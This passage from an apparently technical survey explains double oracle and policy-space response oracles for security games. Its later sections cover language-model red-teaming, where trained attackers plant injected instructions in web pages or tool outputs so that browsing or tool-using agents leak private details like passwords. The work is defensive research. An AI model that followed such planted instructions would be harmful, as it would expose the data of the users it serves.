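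Bošanský and colleagues tested this on a border game in which an evader tries to cross a small map while two patrol units search for them. Neither side sees the other, but the evader leaves tracks unless they spend two turns on a move. The game trees had up to about $10^{11}$ nodes. In one version, the standard linear program for the whole game took 352 seconds, and the fastest variant of double oracle took 21. It stored 692 of the patrol's 273,099 sequences, or 0.25%. On a map with more connections, the linear program ran out of memory, while double oracle finished in less than five seconds.

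How much double oracle helps depends on the game. On a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks, the linear program ran out of memory, as did counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard approximate method that learns by repeatedly passing through the whole game tree. Double oracle solved the game in about five hours using less than 1% of the sequences, and in two hours when the default rule tried sensible moves first. In simplified poker, the equilibrium used around 5% of the sequences in larger versions, and double oracle was often slower than the linear program when the linear program fitted in memory. Bošanský and colleagues could not say exactly which games suit the method, but they suspect that long games do, because one best response then adds several useful actions at once.

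### Choosing which alerts to inspect

In computer security the game tree is usually too large to search, so researchers train a neural network as the oracle, which makes each best response approximate. Tong, Laszka and their co-workers did this for network monitoring, where detection software commonly raises far more alerts than analysts can read, and almost all of them are false. If analysts always start with the alerts marked most urgent, an attacker can choose attacks that raise only low-priority alerts.

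Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model alert inspection as a zero-sum game over many time periods. In each period, the attacker sees all waiting alerts and launches attacks within a budget, and the defender then inspects some of the alerts within a budget of its own. An attack fails if the defender inspects any alert it raised. Otherwise, the defender suffers a loss that depends on the type of attack.

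For each oracle call, Tong and colleagues trained two small neural networks by reinforcement learning, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good those actions are. The opponent draws one policy from its mixture at the start of each practice episode, so the learner faces the whole mixture over the course of training. The defender's network sets the share of the budget for each type of alert, because picking individual alerts would give it an unmanageable number of options. The loop ended in fewer than 15 rounds, which they attribute partly to this compact way of describing policies.

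The intrusion test used Suricata, an open-source detection program, on recorded traffic from ten office computers and five attacking laptops. False alerts were scaled up a hundredfold to resemble a larger network, which gave about 91,800 every half hour. The defender could inspect 500 to 1,500 alerts in that time. The trained mixture cut the defender's loss by about half compared with spreading inspections evenly over alert types. Spreading inspections evenly did much better than following Suricata's priority ranking. A wrong guess about the attacker's budget raised the loss by only about 5%.

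The second test, on credit card fraud, also included two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO, which were too slow for the intrusion data. The trained mixture beat all alternatives, typically by at least 25%, when the attacker played a trained best response. Against an attacker who greedily chose the most damaging frauds, RIO beat the mixture by 8% with a small inspection budget and 13% with a larger one. This is normal for an equilibrium strategy like the mixture, which gives up some of the gain from a predictable opponent. With the larger budget, however, a more careful attacker could raise RIO's loss by nearly 18%.

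Tong and colleagues trained their test attacker with the same procedure that produced the training attackers, so a stronger learner might have found a larger loss.

### Contests for control of servers

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) used learned oracles for a defender who keeps changing the system under attack. The game has ten servers and lasts 1,000 steps. The attacker probes servers to take control of them. A first probe succeeds about 5% of the time, but the attacker learns from each failure, so the fourteenth succeeds about half the time. The defender can reimage a server, restoring it to a clean state, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. The defender sees the probes but not which servers the attacker controls.

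Each oracle call trains a network for 500 games with deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of every possible action. The stored sets start with hand-written rules, such as reimaging on a schedule. The loop then trains an attacker, solves the restricted game again, and trains a defender against the updated mixture. Eghtesad and colleagues report that this finds effective policies with a manageable amount of computation.

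Their game is not zero-sum. In one version, the attacker gains from any server that is offline, so a defender who reimages too often helps the attacker, and each probe reduces the attacker's payoff. The bounds in the previous section therefore do not apply. Different equilibria can give the defender different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to give the best worst-case payoff.

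Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, studied a simpler contest based on FlipIt, an older game about stealthy takeovers. Two players compete for one resource over 100 steps and earn a point for each step they own it. A player loses two points for seizing it and one for checking who owns it. Neither player learns of a takeover without acting. Their method, Flip-PSRO, uses reinforcement learning to train a defender against a pool of five rule-based attackers. Some attackers seize the resource on a fixed schedule, and others check first and seize it when they have lost control.

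Flip-PSRO keeps the population of attackers but weights them equally, or by a formula that gives harder ones more weight, instead of using equilibrium weights. Cadet and colleagues compared several such formulas with iterated best response, which trained the defender against the five attackers one after another. They also trained a specialist defender against each attacker to see what reward was achievable. The table gives each defender's average reward over the five attackers and its lowest reward against any one of them.

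| Defender's training | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 9.2 |
| Pool, equal weights | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| Pool, weighted by shortfall from the specialist | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Pool, weighted by failure to hold the resource half the time | 31.1 | 16.4 |
| Pool, weighted by failure to hold it 70% of the time | 27.4 | 9.3 |

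The defender trained on one attacker after another scored 23.5 points against the last attacker, nearly matching the specialist's 23.7. Against the second it scored 9.2, while the specialist scored 42. This looks like the forgetting that latest-opponent training risks, although the defender was only five points short of the specialist against the first attacker. Keeping all five attackers in the pool was not enough, since equal weights gave almost the same lowest reward. The choice of weights mattered more. The formula with the best average left a clear weak spot, while the one that tracked the shortfall from the specialist came close to the best possible result against the hardest attacker. A developer who cares about worst cases would choose the second formula despite its lower average.

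Flip-PSRO also did better against seven attackers that were not in the pool, with an average reward of about 32, compared with 14 for training on one attacker after another. These attackers followed the same kinds of rule as those in the pool but with different timings, so the test covers only variations on familiar attacks. An attacker trained to find the defender's weaknesses would be a harder test.

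### Why these problems suit the method

All of these games have a defined set of actions, such as the streets on a road map or the fixed alert types in an alert system. An oracle can search this set, or at least a network can learn to choose from it. But the modeller decides which actions to include, and the equilibrium guarantees nothing about attacks that are left out. Tong and colleagues excluded one of the eight attacks in their intrusion data because it raised no alerts, so no inspection policy could catch it. That was reasonable for comparing inspection policies, but a company using the result would still be exposed to that attack.

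Payoffs are also easy to measure. Whether a path crosses a checkpoint can be checked directly, and a simulator can play thousands of server contests with little computation to fill in the table of results. The weights on different outcomes are more debatable. Tong and colleagues set the damage from each intrusion using a standard severity score, which is a rough guide to what a break-in would cost a particular company.

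Finally, the defender can randomise in practice. Police can draw a new set of checkpoints every day, and analysts can wait until a batch of alerts has arrived before drawing which to read. If they draw afresh each time, the attacker can learn only the probabilities from past draws. Authorities have acted on recommendations from systems based on game theory, and Bošanský and colleagues list examples for placing airport checkpoints, scheduling air marshals on flights and patrolling ports. An attacker at a checkpoint also risks arrest, whereas someone whose jailbreak fails can often try again.

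## Training against a mixture: policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalises the learned double-oracle loops that researchers used for alert inspection and server defence. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for games too large to search. Each strategy it stores is a complete policy, usually a neural network. PSRO replaces exact best responses with trained ones and exact payoffs with estimates from simulated matches. It also lets the developer weight past opponents in any way, whereas double oracle always weights them by the equilibrium of the restricted game.

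### One round of PSRO

Each side starts with one policy, which in the original version acts at random. A round then has four steps.

1. Play every stored policy of one side against every stored policy of the other many times, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a meta-strategy from the table. This gives the probability with which each stored policy will serve as a training opponent.
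3. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. At the start of each practice match, draw an opponent from the other side's meta-strategy and keep its parameters frozen.
4. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 1, where only the new rows and columns need matches.

Freezing the opponents makes step 3 an ordinary learning problem. The learner's environment stays fixed, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. If both sides learned at once, each learner's environment would keep changing, and many of these algorithms would lose their convergence guarantees.

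PSRO with equilibrium weights has a weaker form of double oracle's guarantee. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that it eventually reaches an equilibrium of any finite game, as long as training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. This can take a very long time, because PSRO inherits double oracle's exponential worst case. In practice, developers stop when training no longer produces a better policy. Oliehoek and co-workers named the result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium in 2019, because developers know only that they found no improvement with the available computing power. The measured gap between the bounds $u$ and $\ell$ can also be smaller than the true gap, because trained opponents may fall short of true best responses.

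### Choosing the weights

Lanctot and colleagues write a meta-strategy as a list of probabilities, one for each of the $K$ stored opponents, from oldest to newest, and one for the opponent still in training. In this notation, several older methods differ only in their probabilities.

| Weights on the stored opponents, then on the one in training | Method |
|---|---|
| 0, …, 0, 1, then 0 | Latest-opponent training |
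| 0, …, 0, 0, then 1 | Co-training (independent reinforcement learning) |
| 1/K, …, 1/K, then 0 | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the payoff table, then 0 | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues were dissatisfied with both equal and equilibrium weights. Equal weights ignore how strong each opponent is. Equilibrium weights can be zero for many stored opponents, and a policy that never trains against those opponents may play badly in situations that only they create. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues gave every opponent a minimum probability of $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $K+1$ is the number of opponents. With ten opponents and $\gamma = 0.4$, each gets at least 4%.

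One of their rules for setting the rest of the weights, projected replicator dynamics, comes from models of evolution. Let $x$ be one side's weights, $y$ the other side's, and $A$ the payoff table. The weight of policy $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\big].$$

The bracketed term is the policy's payoff against the other side's mixture minus its own side's average payoff. Policies that do better than average gain weight. Whenever a weight drops below the minimum, the program moves the weights to the nearest permitted ones.

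Their evidence that a single training partner is not enough came from laser tag, a simulated game in which players score by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained pairs of policies together several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired policies from different runs. The pair's combined reward fell from 30.4 to 20.0 on the smallest map and from 20.2 to 5.7 on the largest, because each policy had adapted to its own partner's behaviour. When they trained ten policies per side against mixtures, swapping partners reduced the reward by only 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. The comparison favours the mixtures, since that method trained about ten times as many policies. The game is also not zero-sum, because a player loses no points when hit. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a goal together, swapping partners made almost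 no difference with either method.

The team also tested whether the mixture was still needed after training. On the two smaller maps, the newest policy alone lost 14.7% and 27% of its reward in the swap, while the mixture lost 5.5% and 8.2%. On the largest map, the newest policy lost less than the mixture, 11.8% compared with 15%.

In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, a minimum probability $\gamma$ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 gave the largest winnings against weak fixed opponents.

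### What a round costs

With $K$ policies on each side, the payoff table has $K^2$ entries, and with $n$ players it has $K^n$. If the payoff is a success rate near 50%, measuring one entry to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 matches. Adding a 21st policy to each side creates 41 new entries, which take about 41,000 matches to measure. That takes little compute for a card game but a lot for long exchanges between large models. A method that sets its weights without the table, such as equal weighting, doesn't need these matches. Zhou and co-workers built a PSRO variant on this observation in 2022.

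Training usually takes more computation than filling the table. In the experiments on small games described below, each round took about 800,000 practice matches, although none of the games had more than 10,000 states. Every new policy also starts from scratch, so it must relearn the basics of the game before it can learn anything about its opponents.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies. The developer fixes the number of levels in advance and trains the policies at all levels simultaneously, each against a mixture of the policies at lower levels. Each process uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies and adjusts the mixture weights based on its own practice matches, so no payoff table is needed. In two-player Leduc poker, exploitability levelled off earlier than in ordinary PSRO, possibly because of the outdated copies.

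Pipeline PSRO, which McAleer and co-workers published in 2020, also trains several levels at once but trains each against the equilibrium of the levels below. It achieved the best results of its time in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the board game Stratego. Another way to avoid relearning the basics is to put the whole population in one network. In NeuPL, which Bighashdel and colleagues describe, all policies share parameters, so skills learned against one opponent carry over to the next.

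### When exploitability rises

PSRO shares double oracle's weakness that exploitability can rise from one round to the next. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-option game. Option 2 beats option 1 by one point, option 3 beats option 2 by two points, and every other pairing is a draw. If both players start with option 1, each could gain one point by switching to option 2, so the total exploitability, which is the sum of both players' possible gains, is 2. After both add option 2, the restricted equilibrium is for both to play it. Each could then gain two points by switching to option 3, so the total rises to 4, and stopping here would give a worse result than at the start. The next round adds option 3 and reaches the full game's equilibrium. In a version with ten options, exploitability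 rises in every round except the last.

The fault lies in solving a game in which both sides are restricted. McAleer and colleagues therefore propose anytime double oracle, which solves one game for each side, with only that side restricted to its stored strategies. In the notation of attacks and defences, the defender's mixture solves

$$\min_{p \in \Delta(D')}\; \max_{a \in A}\; \sum_{d \in D'} p_d\, M(d,a),$$

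where $\Delta(D')$ is the set of all mixtures of stored defences. The maximum runs over every possible attack, whether or not anyone has stored it. In the three-option game, the solution after the first round plays option 1 two thirds of the time and option 2 one third of the time. Options 2 and 3 each gain 2/3 of a point against this mixture, so the total exploitability is 4/3. It can never rise, because each new strategy only enlarges the set of mixtures over which the program minimises. The algorithm ends at an equilibrium after at most as many rounds as the game has pure strategies.

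Solving this problem exactly means searching all possible attacks, which PSRO is designed to avoid. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by alternating between two steps until the round ends. It trains the opponent briefly against the current mixture, then shifts weight towards the stored policies that do best against that opponent. This takes no more practice matches than ordinary PSRO. If the opponent were always an exact best response and each round reached the best mixture to within $\varepsilon$, exploitability would never rise by more than $2\varepsilon$ from one round to the next.

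The bound does not cover actual runs, because the opponents in them are not exact best responses. McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability seldom rose much and was often lower than with PSRO. The exceptions were a tiny version of Battleship, where results varied more than with PSRO, and the bidding game Goofspiel, where results swung widely between rounds. The team suspects the weights in those games did not have time to settle within each round.

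Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection that Yongzhao Wang and co-workers raised in 2022. As a population grows, its least exploitable mixture can never get worse, whatever opponents the policies trained against. This guarantee is a good reason to output that mixture at the end, but not by itself a reason to train against it. In one of McAleer and colleagues' own tests, ordinary PSRO did only slightly worse than anytime PSRO when it kept the least exploitable equilibrium found so far, which supports the objection. Much of anytime PSRO's benefit seems to come from not replacing a good mixture with a newer, weaker one.

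### Adding a mixture as a single policy

In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 options, the only equilibrium plays each option with equal probability. Anytime PSRO, like ordinary PSRO, adds deterministic policies, so it has to find all 50 before it can play the equilibrium. A single policy that chose uniformly at random among the options would be the equilibrium by itself.

Self-play PSRO, also by McAleer and colleagues, searches for such a policy. Each round has three steps, described here from the defender's side.

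- A new attacker trains against the mixture of stored defenders, which already includes a new, unfinished defender.
- The new defender trains against that attacker.
- The program adjusts the weights of the mixture, as in anytime PSRO.

At the end of the round, the program stores the new defender's average behaviour over the round, along with an ordinary best response. Because the new defender changed its replies as the attacker changed, its average is a mixture of those replies and a rough estimate of an equilibrium strategy. The new defender learns from matches that the other policies are already playing, so training it takes more computation but no extra matches.

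McAleer and colleagues tested self-play PSRO on games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. The tests with policies stored as tables used Leduc poker (9,457 states), tiny Battleship (1,573) and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times (9,841). The tests with neural networks used Liar's Dice, a slightly larger Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. In every game, self-play PSRO was far less exploitable than the other two methods in the early rounds of training, and in the table-based tests its advantage was already large after the first round. After five rounds of training on repeated rock-paper-scissors with neural networks, the final mixture put much more weight on the averaged policies than on the best responses.

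Self-play PSRO's advantage is largest early on. With more rounds, it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, because good weights are harder to find when one of the policies keeps changing. A developer could switch to anytime PSRO partway through, but McAleer and colleagues have no principled rule for when. The plateau matters less in large games, where few developers can run enough rounds to reach it.

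### Populations full of near-copies

A best response often stays the same when the opponent's mixture changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this always holds if the best response is unique. If the mixture changes little between rounds, an imperfect oracle may therefore keep returning policies that behave almost like those already stored, though each new policy still requires a training run and another row in the table.

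Near-copies also distort the training mixture when every attack has equal weight. In the example with three attacks, suppose the attacker's population holds ten near-copies of a1 and one each of a2 and a3. Then a1 makes up 10/12 of the training matches, and the best response is d1, which lets through only 20% of this mixture but 90% of a3. With equilibrium weights against the three specialist defences, the ten copies would together get one third of the weight, and the best response would be the generalist d4. The equilibrium calculation corrects for the copies, but they still take ten training runs to produce.

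Diversity objectives try to prevent the copies by changing what the oracle optimises. A new policy $\pi$ earns its usual payoff against the mixture $\sigma$ plus a bonus for being different from the population $\Pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Div}(\pi, \Pi),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The proposals differ mainly in what they count as different. Xiangyu Liu and co-workers (2021) use two measures. One compares behaviour, meaning which situations a policy reaches and what it does there. The other compares payoffs, as the distance between a new policy's row of results and the rows the population already has. These can disagree. Two prompt injections in different words may succeed against exactly the same models, which makes them different in behaviour but copies in payoffs.

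Perez-Nieves and co-workers (2021) measure the diversity of the whole population with a determinantal point process, a rule for drawing random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. Their measure is the expected size of the subset, which hardly rises when a copy of an existing member joins the population.

Balduzzi and co-workers (2019) instead changed the training opponents. In their method, rectified Nash, each policy trains only against the opponents in the equilibrium mixture that it already beats or ties with, so it builds on its strengths and the population becomes more diverse. Restricting the opponents this way can prevent the algorithm from reaching an equilibrium. In McAleer and colleagues' tests on random games, rectified Nash did better than double oracle but worse than anytime double oracle.

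The more basic problem is that a policy can be unusual but useless. In the running example, an attack that fails against every defence has a row of payoffs unlike any other, but no attacker would use it. Yao and co-workers pointed out in 2023 that measures based on the spread of payoffs have no clear connection to how close the population is to an equilibrium. They proposed rewarding policies that enlarge the set of strategies the population can play by mixing, and showed that a larger set goes with lower population exploitability, the exploitability of the best mixture the population can form.

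Zhang and colleagues drop the bonus and estimate population exploitability directly. Their method, Global PSRO, trains candidate policies against several different meta-strategies in each round. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the population would be with that policy added. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. One network represents all the candidates, which reduces the computation needed. Zhang and colleagues report lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants after the same amount of play. Because the estimates depend on trained opponents, they contain errors that the method's correction can reduce but not remove.

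### Policies written as code

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind replaced the reinforcement-learning oracle with a language model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each new policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and describes the opponents in the current equilibrium, either with source code or with a plain English summary. Otherwise they followed PSRO, running the loop for 20 rounds.

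They compared three ways of producing a program. The simplest takes the model's first attempt. Another tests the program against the current mixture and, if it loses, has the model revise it, up to ten times. The most compute-intensive uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and automatic scoring determines which ones to build on.

One test game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, against 43 programs from international competitions. These range from a program that always plays rock to the competition winners, which switch between many prediction methods. The other was Leduc poker over 100 hands, against a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls, and one that folds whenever possible. The table gives each method's average score over these opponents and its loss to the opponent that did best against it.

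| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Largest loss | Poker: average | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Code, revised when losing | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Regret-minimisation method | 164.8 | 16.3 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | – | – |

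The regret-minimisation row covers a different algorithm for each game. In poker, the algorithm is the near-equilibrium player itself, so its largest loss is zero because of how the team set up the test.

In poker, a stronger oracle gave better results on both measures. In rock-paper-scissors, AlphaEvolve's largest loss was the smallest among the code-writing methods, but its average was also the lowest. Hennes and colleagues explain that PSRO rewards robustness against the strong policies in its mixture, and weak opponents soon drop out. AlphaEvolve's largest loss is uncertain, however, at 25.2 ± 20.3 over five runs.

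The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak evidence that code beats a well-trained network. A player who throws at random in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against every opponent, but the neural-network version lost 423 points to one of them, much worse than random play. The result shows only that the language model was a far better oracle than this particular learner. The largest loss was also measured against a fixed set of opponents, so it is a lower bound on exploitability.

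Information about the opponents mattered a great deal. When the prompt left it out, the programs still averaged 135.3 in rock-paper-scissors, but they lost 614.2 to their worst opponent. Showing the model the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better than showing only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy. The minimum-weight prompt would then describe only that policy, and the model would write a narrow counter to it. The method would in effect be training against only the latest opponent, which it was meant to avoid.

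Because the policies are programs, people can read them. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the next throw and gives far more weight to those that have worked recently. Its average of 238.3 would have placed it between second and third in the competition. The best poker program estimates how likely the opponent is to fold. Against a player who always calls, it stops bluffing and raises only with strong hands. In Hennes and colleagues' poker tests, the AlphaEvolve programs won 110.3 on average from that player, while the near-equilibrium player won 62.1.

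Gemini had probably seen rock-paper-scissors strategies in its training data, but it still had to write replies to new mixtures of opponents. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can work in games such as StarCraft, where a description of the situation and the opponents may not fit in a prompt.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to search for new versions of PSRO. The search starts from a version with equal weights, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the algorithm's code. Each new version runs on a set of small games and gets a higher score if its final exploitability is lower. Exploitability is easy to compute in small games, but a rule that does well there may not suit the large games for which developers need PSRO.

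## Training against a mixture: opponent populations for language models

PSRO needs a payoff table and a training run for every new policy, and both require a lot of compute when each policy is a language model and each match is a long exchange. Developers who train language models against stored opponents have therefore mostly kept a population of opponents without computing an equilibrium over it. They draw opponents with equal probability or favour those with the best past scores. They also store checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during one training run, instead of training each new policy from scratch.

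### A red-teaming game with an equilibrium solver

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that is the closest to PSRO and does compute an equilibrium. The team wanted to stop automated attackers from repeating themselves. An attacker trained against one fixed defender tends to settle on a few kinds of attack, a failure called mode collapse. In an earlier experiment that the team cites, 54.7% of a trained attacker's prompts asked about stealing and 23.1% about killing. The team attributes this to the fixed target, because repeating an attack that works against an unchanging defender earns as much reward as finding a new one. The attacker may also end up producing strings of characters that no ordinary user would type. A defender that keeps learning removes these easy rewards.

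The Red Teaming Game treats a conversation as a game on two levels. On the lower level, a model writes a sentence by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) per move. On the upper level, each sentence is a move, and attacker and defender take turns for a limited number of rounds. The upper level matters because an attacker whose first request fails can use the defender's answer to steer the rest of the conversation.

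Ma and colleagues' Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) looks for an equilibrium of this game. It keeps a population of attacker models, which stand in for human testers with different backgrounds and tactics, and also trains the defending side. GRTS uses Nash solvers and fictitious play to solve the restricted game among the stored models, which the team calls the meta-game, and repeats the process to reduce exploitability. To counter mode collapse, the team adds a measure of attack diversity to the meta-game analysis, much as PSRO researchers add diversity bonuses.

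The GRTS paper claims that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium. This guarantee, like PSRO's, assumes that training can find improvements where they exist. Nobody can check that assumption for language models, because a conversation can take practically any form.

Ma and colleagues also report that red-teaming has the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and co-workers proposed in 2020 for many real games. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the number of styles at that level that beat one another in circles. Beginners and masters have few such cycles, while players of middling skill have many. In a game with this shape, a learner with only a few opponents can keep cycling between styles at the middle level, whereas one that must beat a large and varied set has to become stronger. Ma and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs a population of opponents.

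The paper also reports that GRTS found varied and less obvious attacks on several language models, and that training over several rounds of dialogue made the attackers more aggressive and the defenders safer. The experiments date from 2023, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models. The work is interesting today mainly because it used the full PSRO method, including the equilibrium that later systems left out.

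### Keeping every earlier attacker

ARLAS, a method from Google, keeps a population on one side only. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language-model agent to carry out tasks in a web browser, together with an attacker that plants instructions in the pages. They use BrowserGym, a simulated browser with short tasks, and put invented private details, such as an address and a password, in the agent's prompt. At each of up to five steps, the attacker reads a simplified text version of the page and writes an injection, which the program inserts at a random line. The agent then chooses an action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. The attack succeeds if that action contains any of the private details.

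Rewards come only at the end of an episode. A leak gives the attacker +1 and the agent −1, and a completed task gives the reverse. If the agent fails the task without leaking anything, both get −1. Because of this last outcome, the game is not zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. The agent also gets the same reward for a leak as for an unfinished task, so an agent that is about to fail anyway gains nothing by protecting the data.

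The team trained two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. At first they seldom succeeded in either role, so reinforcement learning had few successes to learn from. The team therefore recorded 10,000 episodes with larger models from the same families and trained the small models to imitate the successful episodes.

In iteration $i$ of the main training, the agent meets an attacker drawn with equal probability from all $i$ attacker checkpoints so far. By the fifteenth iteration, the newest attacker supplies only about one in fifteen of the agent's training episodes. The attacker meets only the newest agent, because Wang and colleagues don't want it to earn rewards from tricks that the newest agent already resists. The agent's side therefore resembles fictitious play, while the attacker's side is ordinary co-training. The method has no payoff table and computes no equilibrium.

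To test whether the population matters, the team ran ARLAS without it, pairing the newest attacker with the newest agent. They also compared several other methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections, which was not used in training. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Training | Attack success rate (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 24.4 |
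| ARLAS | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| ARLAS without earlier attackers | 6.6 | 23.5 |
| SPAG | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| Frozen attacker | 6.5 | 25.7 |
| Task practice without attacks | 8.0 | 21.4 |

When trained without the earlier attackers, ARLAS was no safer than the untrained model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical. The ablation shows that the population helped ARLAS, but not that defenders in general need one, since SPAG, an older co-training method that always pairs the newest attacker with the newest agent, reached the same 5.4% without a population.

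The differences are also small. The untrained model already resisted about 94% of the attacks, and the best methods stopped fewer than one more attack in every hundred. For Qwen3 14B, ARLAS reduced the attack success rate from 1.6% to 1.4%.

The differences were larger on unseen BrowserGym tasks, where the team tested each method's final agent against each method's final attacker. The ARLAS agent leaked least whichever attacker it faced, and the agent trained without earlier attackers did about as well as the one trained against a frozen attacker. This test favours ARLAS somewhat, because the strongest attacker in it was the one the ARLAS agent had trained with.

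Training may also have stopped too early to tell how well equal weights work. When the team matched agents and attackers from the same stage of training, the attack success rate rose from stage to stage, so the attacker was still gaining on the agent at the end. In a longer run, equal weights would give each new attacker a smaller share of the mixture, as in fictitious play.

Finally, Wang and colleagues measured how much the attacks varied in behaviour, rather than in payoffs. They converted each attack to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the average distance between embeddings grew as checkpoints accumulated.

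### Earlier versions of both sides

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker a history. The defender, Qwen3.5-9B, uses tools in seven simulated settings that include banking, travel, shopping and office work. The attacker starts from the same model and plants text in what the tools return. It may get several chances within one task, and before each one it sees the defender's visible actions and learns that its earlier injections failed. Against the untrained defender, with at most three injections per task, the trained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of cases with full feedback and 29.6% without any.

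Automatic checks determine separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed the user's task. Both can happen in one run, for example when the defender buys what the user asked for but leaks a one-time password. The team therefore reports safe completion, the share of cases in which the defender finishes the task and the attack fails.

The defender's reward is 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing the task without falling for the attack, and −1 for falling for it. A defender that does nothing always gets −0.2. A defender that falls for the attack with probability $p$ and otherwise completes the task gets $1 - 2p$ on average, which is better whenever $p$ is below 0.6, so even a fairly vulnerable defender does better by attempting the task. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack and at most 0.05 for a failed one in the correct format. The two rewards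 do not sum to zero, so the team calls the game general-sum.

Before co-training, the attacker learns from 3,995 successful attack conversations produced by stronger models. During co-training, the program keeps up to four frozen earlier versions of each side and divides the attacked tasks as follows.

- In 40%, the newest attacker meets the newest defender, and both learn.
- In 25%, a stored attacker meets the newest defender, and only the defender learns.
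- In 25%, the newest attacker meets a stored defender, and only the attacker learns.
- In 10%, the newest defender faces fixed attack templates.

Stored versions earn their places by their scores. A new candidate must first play at least 32 matches in each of the seven settings. Its fitness $S_i$ is its average recent reward, with every setting counting equally. When the program fills the places, it draws candidates with probabilities proportional to

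$$w_i = S_i - \min_j S_j + 0.01.$$

If four candidates have fitness 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, their chances of being picked in the first draw are 43%, 33%, 22% and 2%. If the pool is large enough, the program discards the half with the lowest fitness before drawing.

This rule can go wrong in ways that an equilibrium calculation avoids. Suppose one stored attacker fails against most defenders but is the only one that can beat a certain kind. Its average reward is low, so it will probably lose its place, although a defender that never trains against it may remain vulnerable to its attack. Near-copies of a successful attacker can also take several places. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and did not compare it with equilibrium weights.

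One reason to avoid computing an equilibrium is the number of runs needed to fill the payoff table. Measuring four attackers against four defenders on the 1,187 cases of the team's main test would take about 19,000 runs, and replacing one model per side would then take about 8,300 more. Doing that at each of some twenty refreshes would take more runs than the roughly 129,000 adaptive ones the team logged in training. A developer could use fewer cases and accept noisier payoffs. Even without a table, the stored models take up 16 of the 56 GPUs used for co-training.

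### How much the histories helped

The main test uses an attacker that is frozen after co-training but still adapts its injections to the defender's actions within a task. The first two defenders in the table were not co-trained.

| Defender | Attack success rate (%) | Safe completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on fixed attack templates | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-trained without histories | 28.1 | 52.9 |
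| Co-trained with histories for both sides | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.2 | 76.2 |

The histories lowered the attack success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Each figure is an average over three evaluations of one trained model, so the spread between evaluations reflects only randomness in the test. A second training run with the same settings could easily differ by more than two points.

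In a separate experiment with one run of each version, Zhang and colleagues gave histories to neither side, one side, or both, before any supervised fine-tuning. In the table, the defender's history is a set of old attackers for it to face, and the attacker's history is a set of old defenders. The learning columns, calculated from the mix of pairings, give the share of attacked tasks from which each side learned. The last column gives the resulting attacker's success rate against the untrained defender, counting only cases where the attacker had a chance to inject.

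| Histories | Defender learned from (%) | Attacker learned from (%) | Safe completion (%) | Attacker's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Defender only | 100 | 40 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
| Attacker only | 50 | 90 | 52.7 | 63.1 |
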